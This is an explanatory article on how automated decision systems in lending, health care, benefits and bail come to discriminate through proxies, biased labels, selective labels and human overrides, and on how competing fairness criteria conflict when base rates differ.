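# Building AI decision systems that allow for context and human bias without discriminating

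## How decision systems come to discriminate

A decision system is software that scores, ranks or judges people, together with the rule and the staff that turn its output into a decision. Banks use these systems to price loans, employers use them to sort job applicants, and public agencies use them to choose which families or benefit claims an inspector should look at. Many of the systems learn from records of people's past decisions and their outcomes, and a model that reproduces those records faithfully also reproduces their flaws. Human bias here means a systematic error or an unequal standard in people's judgements. It can affect both the old records and how staff use the output. A system that applies the same rule to everyone can also be unfair if the rule ignores relevant circumstances.

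Anti-discrimination law restricts decisions based on certain attributes, called protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. The list varies by statute. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers marital status and income from public assistance (*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, 2025).

### From records to a decision

A hypothetical lender has files on ten years of loans, which record each borrower's income, debts, job history and postcode, and whether the borrower paid. Its analysts have to choose a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. They choose "missed three payments in a row" and call it default. The lender wants to know whether a person is creditworthy, but nobody can observe that. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) points out that designers have to use observable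 stand-ins for qualities such as reliability and financial stability.

The analysts then fit a model that gives each application a score, in this case the estimated chance of default in per cent. The lender flags every application that scores above a threshold of 30. Dana's scores 34, so it goes to a loan officer, who can refuse the loan or override the flag and grant it. The lender automatically grants loans to applicants who score below 30.

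To see how well the threshold works, suppose that 1,000 people apply and that somebody could know what each of them would do with a loan. Of these, 200 would default. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that truly has the outcome in question, is therefore 20%. A confusion matrix sets the flags against the truth:

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 230 |
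| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

"Positive" only means that the system flagged the person, which counts against a loan applicant. The true positive rate is the share of real defaulters that the system flags, 150 out of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of good payers that it flags, 80 out of 800 (including Dana), or 10%. Lowering the threshold would catch more defaulters but also flag more people who would have paid.

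An auditor makes this table for each group and compares the rates. Groups often differ in base rate, so the tables seldom match on every line. The formal fairness criteria specify which lines should match.

### Why deleting the characteristic does not make a model neutral

A group-blind model, built from files with the protected characteristic removed, can still disadvantage a protected group. Suppose the lender deletes ethnicity from its files. Of the 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to an ethnic minority, and 160 of them live in the city's northern postcode. Only 200 of the other 800 applicants live there. Borrowers from that postcode defaulted more often in the past, so the model adds six points to the score of anyone who lives there. This raises the scores of 80% of the minority applicants and 25% of the others. Dana lives in the northern postcode, and without the six points she would have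 scored 28 and received her loan.

The postcode is a proxy, a variable that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses much the same example. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early computer-science paper on the subject, calls the general problem redundant encoding. It gives the example of a Facebook profile, where deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields would almost surely not hide that the owner is gay, because the rest of the profile reveals it.

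Other information about a person can be a strong proxy for a protected characteristic. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a protected characteristic from the other columns of several well-known data sets. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random member of one group as more likely to belong to that group than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.93 for sex in a data set used to predict who earns over $50,000, and 0.69 for race in the Compas data on US criminal defendants.

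A lender that also removed every proxy for race would have little left to predict with. Income, credit score and debt all correlate with race in the United States, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* notes, and lenders use them because they predict repayment.

A decision system can discriminate using only a few variables, as a Dutch case shows. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a simple rule-based risk profile to choose which students to check for wrongly claimed grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested the process on more than 250,000 students and found disparities that disadvantaged those with a non-European migration background. The profile used level of education, age and distance from the parents' home, but not ethnicity. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse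 than thought* (2024), students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch descent to be classed as high risk, because they tend to live closer to their parents.

A model that ignores group membership can also misjudge people when no one involved is prejudiced. Suppose that women with a given loan file have a 10% risk of default and men with the same file have a 20% risk. A model that cannot tell them apart will estimate a risk between the two and overcharge the women. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in about 80,000 loans from a US online lending platform whose model excluded race and gender. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid more than their risk warranted. Black borrowers seem to have paid less than their risk warranted, since their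 loans earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. This evidence is imperfect because the platform inferred race and gender from names and addresses. It also withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers had to rebuild the model from the same inputs.

### Where human bias enters

Human bias enters a decision system through the labels, the selection of cases whose outcomes become known, and the way staff use the output.

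The first source of discrimination is the labels in the training data. Suppose the lender's collections department used to give southern customers a phone call and a week's grace after a third missed payment, but recorded northern customers as defaulters the same day. Two borrowers who behaved identically could then have different labels, and a model trained on those labels would learn the difference as if the borrowers had behaved differently. Real records have the same defect. Arrest data reflect where the police patrol, and medical data omit undiagnosed illnesses.

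Ceccon and colleagues measured the harm from biased labels by deliberately mislabelling data. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable, trained a model on the result and tested it on unaltered data. In the income data, before any labels were changed, the model recognised male high earners 8 percentage points more often than female ones. Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap to 21 points, and mislabelling all of them widened it to 55. Having too few women in the data mattered much less. With 80% of the women removed, the gap was 9 points. In the Compas data, where proxies for race are weak, even total mislabelling barely changed the gap. This makes sense because a model can learn to apply the wrong labels to a group only if it can identify the group. Otherwise, the harm spreads to everyone. Although the researchers hadn't altered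 the test data, it still contained any bias in the original records.

The selection problem is easier to overlook. The top row of the confusion matrix above counts what the 230 flagged applicants would have done, but a real lender that refuses them never finds out. It won't learn that Dana would have repaid, so it can't use her case to correct the model. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A lender sees repayment only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes, and an employer sees job performance only if it hires. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where the problem occurs, including medical testing, child welfare, policing and financial auditing.

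Statisticians have standard corrections for a skewed sample, such as giving more weight to the few approved applicants of some type so that they also represent those who were refused. This requires some approved applicants of each type, so it fails if earlier loan officers refused everyone with a career break. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the files contain everything the decision makers knew.

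Files usually omit some of what the decision maker saw. A loan officer might have lent to people with career breaks only when they brought a signed job offer, but never recorded the offer. The files would then show these borrowers repaying reliably, and a model would make career breaks look safer than they are. When the data lack facts that the decision maker saw, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can offer only partial identification, which narrows the answer to a range. The cleanest remedy is to observe some cases at random. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reported that the Dutch education minister ordered random checks for student grants after dropping the risk profiles, so that every student would be equally likely to be checked. Random checks spread the burden evenly and produce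 records that later analysts can trust.

Some people defer to software even when they have information that would expose its mistake, which researchers call automation bias. Others stop trusting it after seeing it err, even where it still outperforms human judgement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines how these reactions affect loan decisions. A loan officer who accepts a biased flag against an applicant passes the bias on. Overriding the flag may bring in knowledge that the model lacks, but an officer can also override a favourable score and refuse the loan. If that happens more often to one group, the group ends up worse off than with the software alone.

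Giving a person the final decision can narrow or widen the disparities an algorithm would produce, so it is not a safeguard until someone has checked how that person decides. Call screeners in Allegheny County, who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, narrowed the gap between Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced, according to research reviewed in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also estimates that following the algorithm alone would have widened disparities in investigations. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, as *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) recounts. In the Dutch case, the profile was only part of the problem. The consultancy PwC found that civil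 servants choosing whom to examine more closely also carried out more checks in areas with many immigrants, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported.

### Two senses of context

The complaint that a system "ignores context" can mean two quite different things.

Context can change what a fact means. Dana's job history has a two-year gap, which added five points to her score. She spent those years at home with a small child. *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021), a large analysis of résumés, measures a gap as most software would, by counting the months between the end of one job and the start of the next. It notes that maternity leave, medical problems and prison can all produce one. A model that has only the number of months must treat all these people according to the same average. It is also unclear whether gaps predict anything about work. *BiasLab* (2026)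 tested ten language models, and the answers from all ten leaned towards the view that candidates with a gap perform as well as others, but the paper says there was no known published study establishing whether this is true.

Context can also settle whether groups should get the same treatment at all. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) collected cases from US law in which they should not. For example, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may turn away a baseball cap but has to accommodate a hijab. Difference awareness is their term for a language model's ability to recognise when a difference between groups should affect its answer. Of the 37 fairness tests for language models they reviewed, 32 assumed that group differences should never matter, so a model that always ignored groups could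 pass those tests perfectly but would get the hijab case wrong. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models often can detect the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule.

Better data would help Dana. The form could include a box for the reason, or an officer could ask for it. No amount of data about individual applicants would settle the synagogue's case, because deciding it requires someone to know the law or take a moral position.

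### Unequal outcomes and discrimination

Suppose the lender approves 80% of majority applicants and 65% of minority applicants. That gap alone does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in how many people can repay. Comparing default rates is also inconclusive. Coots and colleagues imagine a lender that judges default risk perfectly and lends to everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most borrowers in one group have a 9% risk and most in another have a 3% risk, the groups will default at very different rates even though the lender applies the same rule to everyone.

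Explaining a pay gap does not settle whether it is discriminatory. A study of Uber drivers found that women earned 7% less per hour than men, although the matching algorithm ignored gender. Differences in location, experience and driving speed accounted for the whole gap, and the researchers, some of whom worked for Uber, saw no discrimination. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* accepts the numbers but disputes this interpretation. Women were less likely to drive in areas that were lucrative but less safe. They also left the platform far more often, so they had less experience, and the study did not examine whether harassment by passengers drove them out. Whether this amounts to discrimination depends on one's moral framework. The chapter's more useful point may be that Uber could make harassment easier to report without resolving that question.

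US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. If the invented lender raised scores based on ethnicity itself, that would be disparate treatment. Its six points for the northern postcode could lead to a disparate impact claim, and the lender would then have to show that the postcode is relevant to whether people repay.

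### The order of work

Anyone building a better system for Dana's lender, or judging its current one, should start with the target, because a model trained on a bad label will be wrong however carefully anyone adjusts it later. The next step is to choose the fairness criterion, which sets the rates that should match between groups. That choice should come before asking whether the model should use group membership to meet the criterion and whether the law permits it, and the answers determine which corrections are available. The corrected model then has to suit the staff who will act on its scores. An audit, before launch and again afterwards, has to cover both the scores and the decisions staff actually make.

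## Choosing what to predict and finding human bias in the records

A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients has a record of what each patient's care cost, but no single record of how ill each patient is. It could train a model to predict cost as a substitute, but two labels that both seem to represent "need" can lead to quite different people being selected, even when the patients, inputs and training method are the same.

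### Cost in place of illness

The best-documented case comes from American health care, where health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software picks out the patients who seem to need them most. For *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's inputs and scores, along with later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

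The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the outcome equally often (or, here, cost about the same) whatever their group. An auditor who checked this score against its label, cost, would have found no bias against Black patients.

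The bias appeared when the researchers compared patients' health. Among patients with scores around the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score. This is because the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are just as ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several causes, including transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices, but do not try to separate them. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of cost will rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient.

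To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. All three left out race. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
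| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. But the selected patients then accounted for less of the spending, which is a drawback if the programme exists mainly to save money.

A better algorithm would not have helped, because it would only have predicted cost more accurately. The choice of algorithm generally seems to matter less than the choice of what to predict. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of bail, found that machine learning gave gains about 25% larger than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things.

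News reports often quote a larger figure from the health study, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. This rise came not from a new label but from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. None of the retrained models came close to that share.

Optum, the developer, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In the national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the old label and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%.

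It is unclear whether any hospital used the corrected score. The paper describes adding it to the product as a goal for a future round of development, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported only that the two sides were working on the problem. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

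Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement that the same database reproduces, saying the cost model was only one of the things meant to guide selection, along with the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures give this defence little support. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

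### Pain in place of a doctor's reading

A study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues (2021) used patients' own accounts of their pain instead of an expert's judgement. Among patients whose X-rays received the same severity grade from radiologists, Black patients report more pain on average than white patients. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, or the standard grades might miss damage inside it.

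Training a model to copy the radiologists could not have distinguished between these explanations, because the model would have learned to miss the same damage. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from an X-ray, the pain score the patient had given for that knee. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that they used 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested the network on 1,295 others. They then measured how much of the racial difference in pain remained among patients with equally damaged knees, judging damage first by the doctors' grades and then by the network's.

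The network predicted pain 61% better than the traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap, according to *Assessing Pain Research*, which calls such a result uncommon in machine learning. Because the network saw only the image, the extra pain it explained had to correspond to something visible there, which suggests real damage that the grades overlook. Anyone copying the design should still check that the network isn't detecting signs of race in the image and raising its pain predictions accordingly. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as a new kind of project, in which researchers build a model specifically to remedy a disparity.

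### A model that passes its tests and is still unfair

Both studies had a second measure to compare with the first. Many builders have only the official record, and no test that relies on that record can reveal what is wrong with it.

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claimants in the north of a city, where most of an ethnic minority lives, and 1,000 in the south. In each district, 200 claimants break the rules by hiding income. Inspectors visit the north twice as often, so they catch 100 of the rule-breakers there and 50 in the south. The files list everyone else as compliant. The office then gets an unrealistically accurate model that reproduces those files without error.

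| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded as breaking it | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged by the model | 100 | 50 |
| True positive rate, against the records | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, against the records | 0% | 0% |
| Share of flagged people with a recorded breach | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, against the truth | 50% | 25% |

Every test that compares the flags with the records gives the same result in both districts, because the flags match the records exactly. Yet the model is twice as likely to flag a rule-breaker in the north as one in the south. Comparing the number of flags in each district would show a difference, but the office could reply that it has recorded more cheating in the north.

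A more realistic model would also harm honest people. Say 500 claimants in each district have inconsistent paperwork, including 160 of the district's 200 rule-breakers. Inspectors catch 80 of these rule-breakers in the north and 40 in the south. A model that uses district as an input will score claimants with inconsistent paperwork at 16% in the north and 8% in the south. If the office investigates everyone above 10%, it will investigate all 500 northerners, including 340 who did nothing wrong, and nobody in the south. The scores are still perfectly calibrated against the files. Next year's files will contain even more northern cases because that is where the investigators went.

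Removing the district from the model would help here. Inconsistent paperwork would score 12% everywhere, and the office would investigate 500 people in each district. The model would fit the files less closely but treat people who behave alike more equally. In the loan example in the previous section, removing information about group membership led a lender to overcharge women, so whether to remove such information depends partly on whether the label is sound. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this interaction between inputs and labels, using the care-management case to show how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model identifies.

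### Outcomes nobody observes

The benefits office recorded the wrong outcome for each rule-breaker it missed. A lender or a bail court has no recorded outcome for the people it turned down or locked up, which is the selective labels problem described earlier. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes cases where the outcome exists but is hidden, such as whether a claimant who was never inspected hid income, from cases where the outcome never occurs, such as when a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

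A builder who wants to compare error rates between groups has to account for the missing outcomes for people the system refused. Checking only the people it accepted can mislead, since the refused may differ from them. One option is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes and run the fairness test on those predictions. But the second model also learns from accepted people, so it relies on the assumption that the refused resemble them in ways nobody has observed. Demographic parity requires only that each group be selected at the same rate, so it can be checked without outcomes.

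*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* sets demographic parity aside for that reason and focuses on criteria that need the missing labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* covers both criteria that need those labels and criteria that don't. It lets a builder use different measures for accuracy and fairness, and works out what can be established from the incomplete records about the trade-off between them.

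### What lenient judges reveal about strict ones

Researchers studying courts have a better way to fill the gaps. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. During the years covered by the two studies below, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. The rota largely determines which judge hears a case, so defendants are assigned almost at random, and judges working in the same court at the same time get similar mixes of them. Some judges release far more defendants than others.

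Kleinberg and colleagues tested how well judges rank defendants by risk. They had records of 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013, and trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss court. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. The judges may have misread the risk, or they may have understood and accepted it because they disliked jailing people.

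To separate these explanations, the researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of its defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had simply set a lower bar for jail, its extra detainees could all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third did, and the rest came from across the range of risk, including people the model rated as quite safe.

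The model might have been wrong about them, so the researchers next checked actual outcomes. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and calculated what would have happened if more of them had been jailed, starting with those the model ranked riskiest. Every defendant's outcome was known because all of them had been released. The second most lenient group of judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient group, but their jailing rate was 6.6 percentage points higher. Following the model's ranking would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 2.8 points.

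The comparison depends on lenient and strict judges being equally good at spotting things that aren't in the files. If the lenient judges were better at this, some of the credit given to the model would belong to them. The researchers checked and found no evidence that they were.

The method can estimate the effect of jailing people whom judges released, but not of releasing people whom they jailed. For the latter, Kleinberg and colleagues had to use the outcomes of similar defendants who had been released. On this basis, ranking everyone by the model could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42% without more missed dates. These are the paper's best-known figures but also its least secure, because they assume that judges saw nothing important that the files omit. The overall pattern held under some fairly extreme assumptions about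 what judges might have seen.

The team also built a model that predicted what judges would usually do with a given defendant, and it outperformed the actual judges. When a judge departed from the usual practice, perhaps because of a mood or the defendant's appearance, the departure seems to have added more error than insight. Training a model to copy the average judge removes some of this inconsistency, but it would not remove a prejudice that most judges share.

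### Measuring discrimination in past decisions

The bail model could be set up to reduce missed court dates, the jail population and racial disparities together, but this result does not measure how much of the existing disparity came from discrimination. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) addresses that question using 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. White defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants in the same court at the same time.

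The raw gap could overstate discrimination if the groups differ in risk, but adjusting for criminal records could understate it. If police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who relies on arrest records carries that bias into the decision, and a researcher who adjusts for those records removes the resulting discrimination from the estimate. Arnold and colleagues therefore wanted to compare white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

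Nobody knows how a particular jailed defendant would have behaved if released, but we don't need to know this to find bias in a judge's decisions, as long as we know the average risk of misconduct in each group. Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again. In a hypothetical example, a judge hears 100 white and 100 Black defendants.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 30 | 40 |
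| Would not | 70 | 60 |
| Released, then committed misconduct | 15 | 20 |
| Released, and did not | 60 | 45 |

The judge released 75 white and 65 Black defendants, a gap of 10 points. Of those who would have stayed out of trouble, the judge released 60 out of 70 white defendants (86%) and 45 out of 60 Black ones (75%). Of those who would not, the judge released half in each group. The measure of discrimination is the average of these two gaps, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is:

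(0.65 × 10.7 points) + (0.35 × 0 points) ≈ 7 points

So about 7 of the 10 points separate people who would have behaved identically, and the difference in risk accounts for the other 3.

The court's records supply the bottom two rows of the table, but the top row, average risk, is harder to obtain. If a judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk. No judge does, but some come fairly close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, separately for each race, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Their most cautious estimates of average risk were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

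With those figures, 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%, reflected unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. Two other ways of extending the line gave a share of 79%. About 87% of the judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants who posed the same risk. The paper calls this disparate impact, a term that includes effects no judge intended.

The estimate depends on extending the line correctly, but it has some room for error. Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6%, not 43.6%, for the whole disparity to disappear. The weakest assumption is probably that each judge's leniency relative to colleagues stays about the same over time. When the researchers relaxed it, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

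The outcome may also be biased. If police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, the records exaggerate their risk and the method understates discrimination. Counting only missed court dates, which depend less on the police, gave a similar result. The method also takes the difference in risk as given, even where discrimination in housing, work or policing helped cause it. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, by the same researchers, adapts the approach to an algorithm's recommendations.

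### Checks a builder can run

The easiest check is to train the same model on several plausible labels and see who moves in or out of the selected group. This can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on the three labels from the care-management study and reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) starts with the underlying question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

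Comparing labels this way can show that they disagree, but someone who knows the field has to decide which is closest to the truth. The labels may also all share a flaw. Even a count of chronic conditions misses illness that no doctor has diagnosed, so a group with poor access to doctors will look healthier than it is.

If staff receive cases more or less at random, a builder can compare their decisions. For example, a lender whose loan officers take applications from a common queue could compare the officers' approval rates for each group. Large differences between officers would mean that an applicant's chances depend on which officer reviews the application, and that the records mix several standards. Similar rates wouldn't rule out bias, because all the officers may share it. Detecting a shared bias requires data on outcomes as well as decisions, and the bail method needs a lot of both;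 Arnold and colleagues excluded every judge with fewer than 100 cases. The comparison between officers also isn't valid if senior officers get the difficult applications.

Some labels record someone's opinion, as they did in a welfare model that the city of Amsterdam tried. To check such labels for bias, a builder can hide names and other signs of group membership in a sample of old files and ask several people to label them again under one written standard. If the new labels differ from the old ones more often for one group, the original labellers probably applied an unequal standard.

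Blinding reviewers cannot correct for unequal treatment that changed what customers did. Suppose that some of the invented lender's southern customers paid during the week's grace that northern customers never got. A reviewer would see a payment in the southern file and none in the northern one, and would correctly label them differently. Similarly, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that experiments that change only the name on a patient's profile can underestimate discrimination, because most other signs of ethnicity are harder to change.

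The benefits office could use random checks, the remedy the Dutch minister chose for student grants, and inspect 500 randomly chosen claimants in each district. It would expect to find about 100 rule-breakers in each, which would show that the extra northern cases in its files came from how it had carried out inspections. With samples of that size, the estimated difference between the districts would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Detecting the same relative difference in a rare outcome takes a far larger sample. A lender would have to accept some losses to run the same check, and a court could hardly choose at random whom to jail.

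Random selection also depends on inspectors applying the same standard once they arrive. And it can't fix a label that measures the wrong thing. Insurers know what every patient costs, so the care-management software wasn't missing outcomes, and a random sample of those patients would have shown the same gap in spending.

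## Choosing a fairness criterion

Once builders have a label they have some reason to trust, they must decide which figures should match between groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, but most are variations on a few reasonable-sounding comparisons based on a confusion matrix. When groups have different base rates, no useful system can meet all of these criteria, however accurate it is, so choosing one usually means giving up another.

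### Criteria that compare groups

In the table, TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives in one group, and N is the total number of people in that group. A system meets a criterion if the figure for that criterion is the same for every group.

| Criterion | Figure that has to match | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: (TP + FP) / N | Does the system flag each group equally often? |
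| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR): TP / (TP + FN) | Do people who truly have the outcome get flagged equally often? |
| Equalised odds | TPR, and also the false positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN) | Do people who lack the outcome also get flagged equally often? |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV): TP / (TP + FP) | Is a flag right equally often? |
| Calibration | Share with the outcome among people who score s, for every s | Does a given score mean the same thing? |
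| False positive share | FP / N | How much of each group does the system wrongly flag? |

Equal opportunity suits decisions where people want to be picked, such as a hiring system that flags strong candidates. If the true positive rate is lower for one group, the system misses a larger share of that group's good candidates. At Dana's lender, people don't want to be flagged, and the good payers who are wrongly flagged need protection, so the equivalent safeguard is an equal false positive rate. The textbook chapter *Classification* notes that this reversal often causes confusion.

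A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, although the two criteria look similar, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose most of the majority applicants whom the lender flags have a 60% risk of default, and most of the flagged minority applicants have a 35% risk. Even if every score is accurate, flags will be correct far more often for the majority group. Requiring calibration may also change very little. According to *Classification*, ordinary training tends to produce calibration, at least approximately, as long as group membership can be determined from the model's inputs.

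### Criteria that compare individuals

A company could pick carefully among applicants from one group, pick carelessly among applicants from another, and hire the same share of each. This would meet demographic parity, but strong applicants in the second group would lose out to weak ones from the same group. The weak hires would then do badly and give their group a poor track record.

*Fairness Through Awareness*, the early paper that described redundant encoding, proposed a criterion for individuals instead: people who are similar for the purpose of the task should get similar treatment. In symbols, for any two people x and y,

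D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different the two people are for this task, M(x) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to each possible decision about x, and D measures the difference between two such sets. If d is 0.05 for Dana and another applicant, their chances of getting a loan can differ by at most five percentage points.

The difficulty is finding d, the measure of similarity, because people disagree about whether, for example, a parent with a two-year career gap is "similar" to an applicant without one. Data Responsibly's *Fairness*, a set of course slides, treats d as something the designer already has.

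Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the person's actual group, X is the file, and Ŷ(a′) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group a′. The test has to change more than the ethnicity field in Dana's file, because as a member of the majority she might have grown up elsewhere and have a different postcode. This requires a causal model of what ethnicity affects and by how much. Data alone can rarely establish that a causal model is right, and two analysts with different models could reach opposite conclusions about the same lender.

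A causal criterion is attractive because group statistics alone are not enough to identify the cause of a gap between groups. An official's prejudice and inequality in society can produce identical confusion matrices.

### Why the criteria conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. If a share PPV of all its flags are right, then each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who lack the outcome gives the false positive rate:

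FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The base rate appears in the formula, so two groups with the same TPR and PPV but different base rates will generally have different false positive rates. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
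| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

The system flags the same share of people who have the outcome in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But among people who lack the outcome, it is four times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B.

Equalizing the false positive rates makes one of the other figures unequal. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping its PPV at 80% would limit the system to 125 flags in that group, and it would find only 100 of the 500 people it is looking for. Raising group B's rate to 20% would add 120 wrong flags and cut its PPV to 50%. Even a much better model for group A would not satisfy every criterion. If it still found 400 people but made only 25 mistakes, its flags would be right 94% of the time in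 group A and 80% in group B. Within the limits of the model's accuracy, a builder can generally choose two of the three figures, and the base rate then determines the third.

Chouldechova used this formula to prove that when base rates differ, a system with the same PPV in both groups can't also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Summaries usually give perfect prediction as the exception. That is slightly too strict, because the proof in *Classification* only requires the system to make at least one false positive. A system that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses many true cases. (A system whose flags are always wrong also escapes the theorem, but nobody would want it.)

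Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who lack the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction of each person's outcome.

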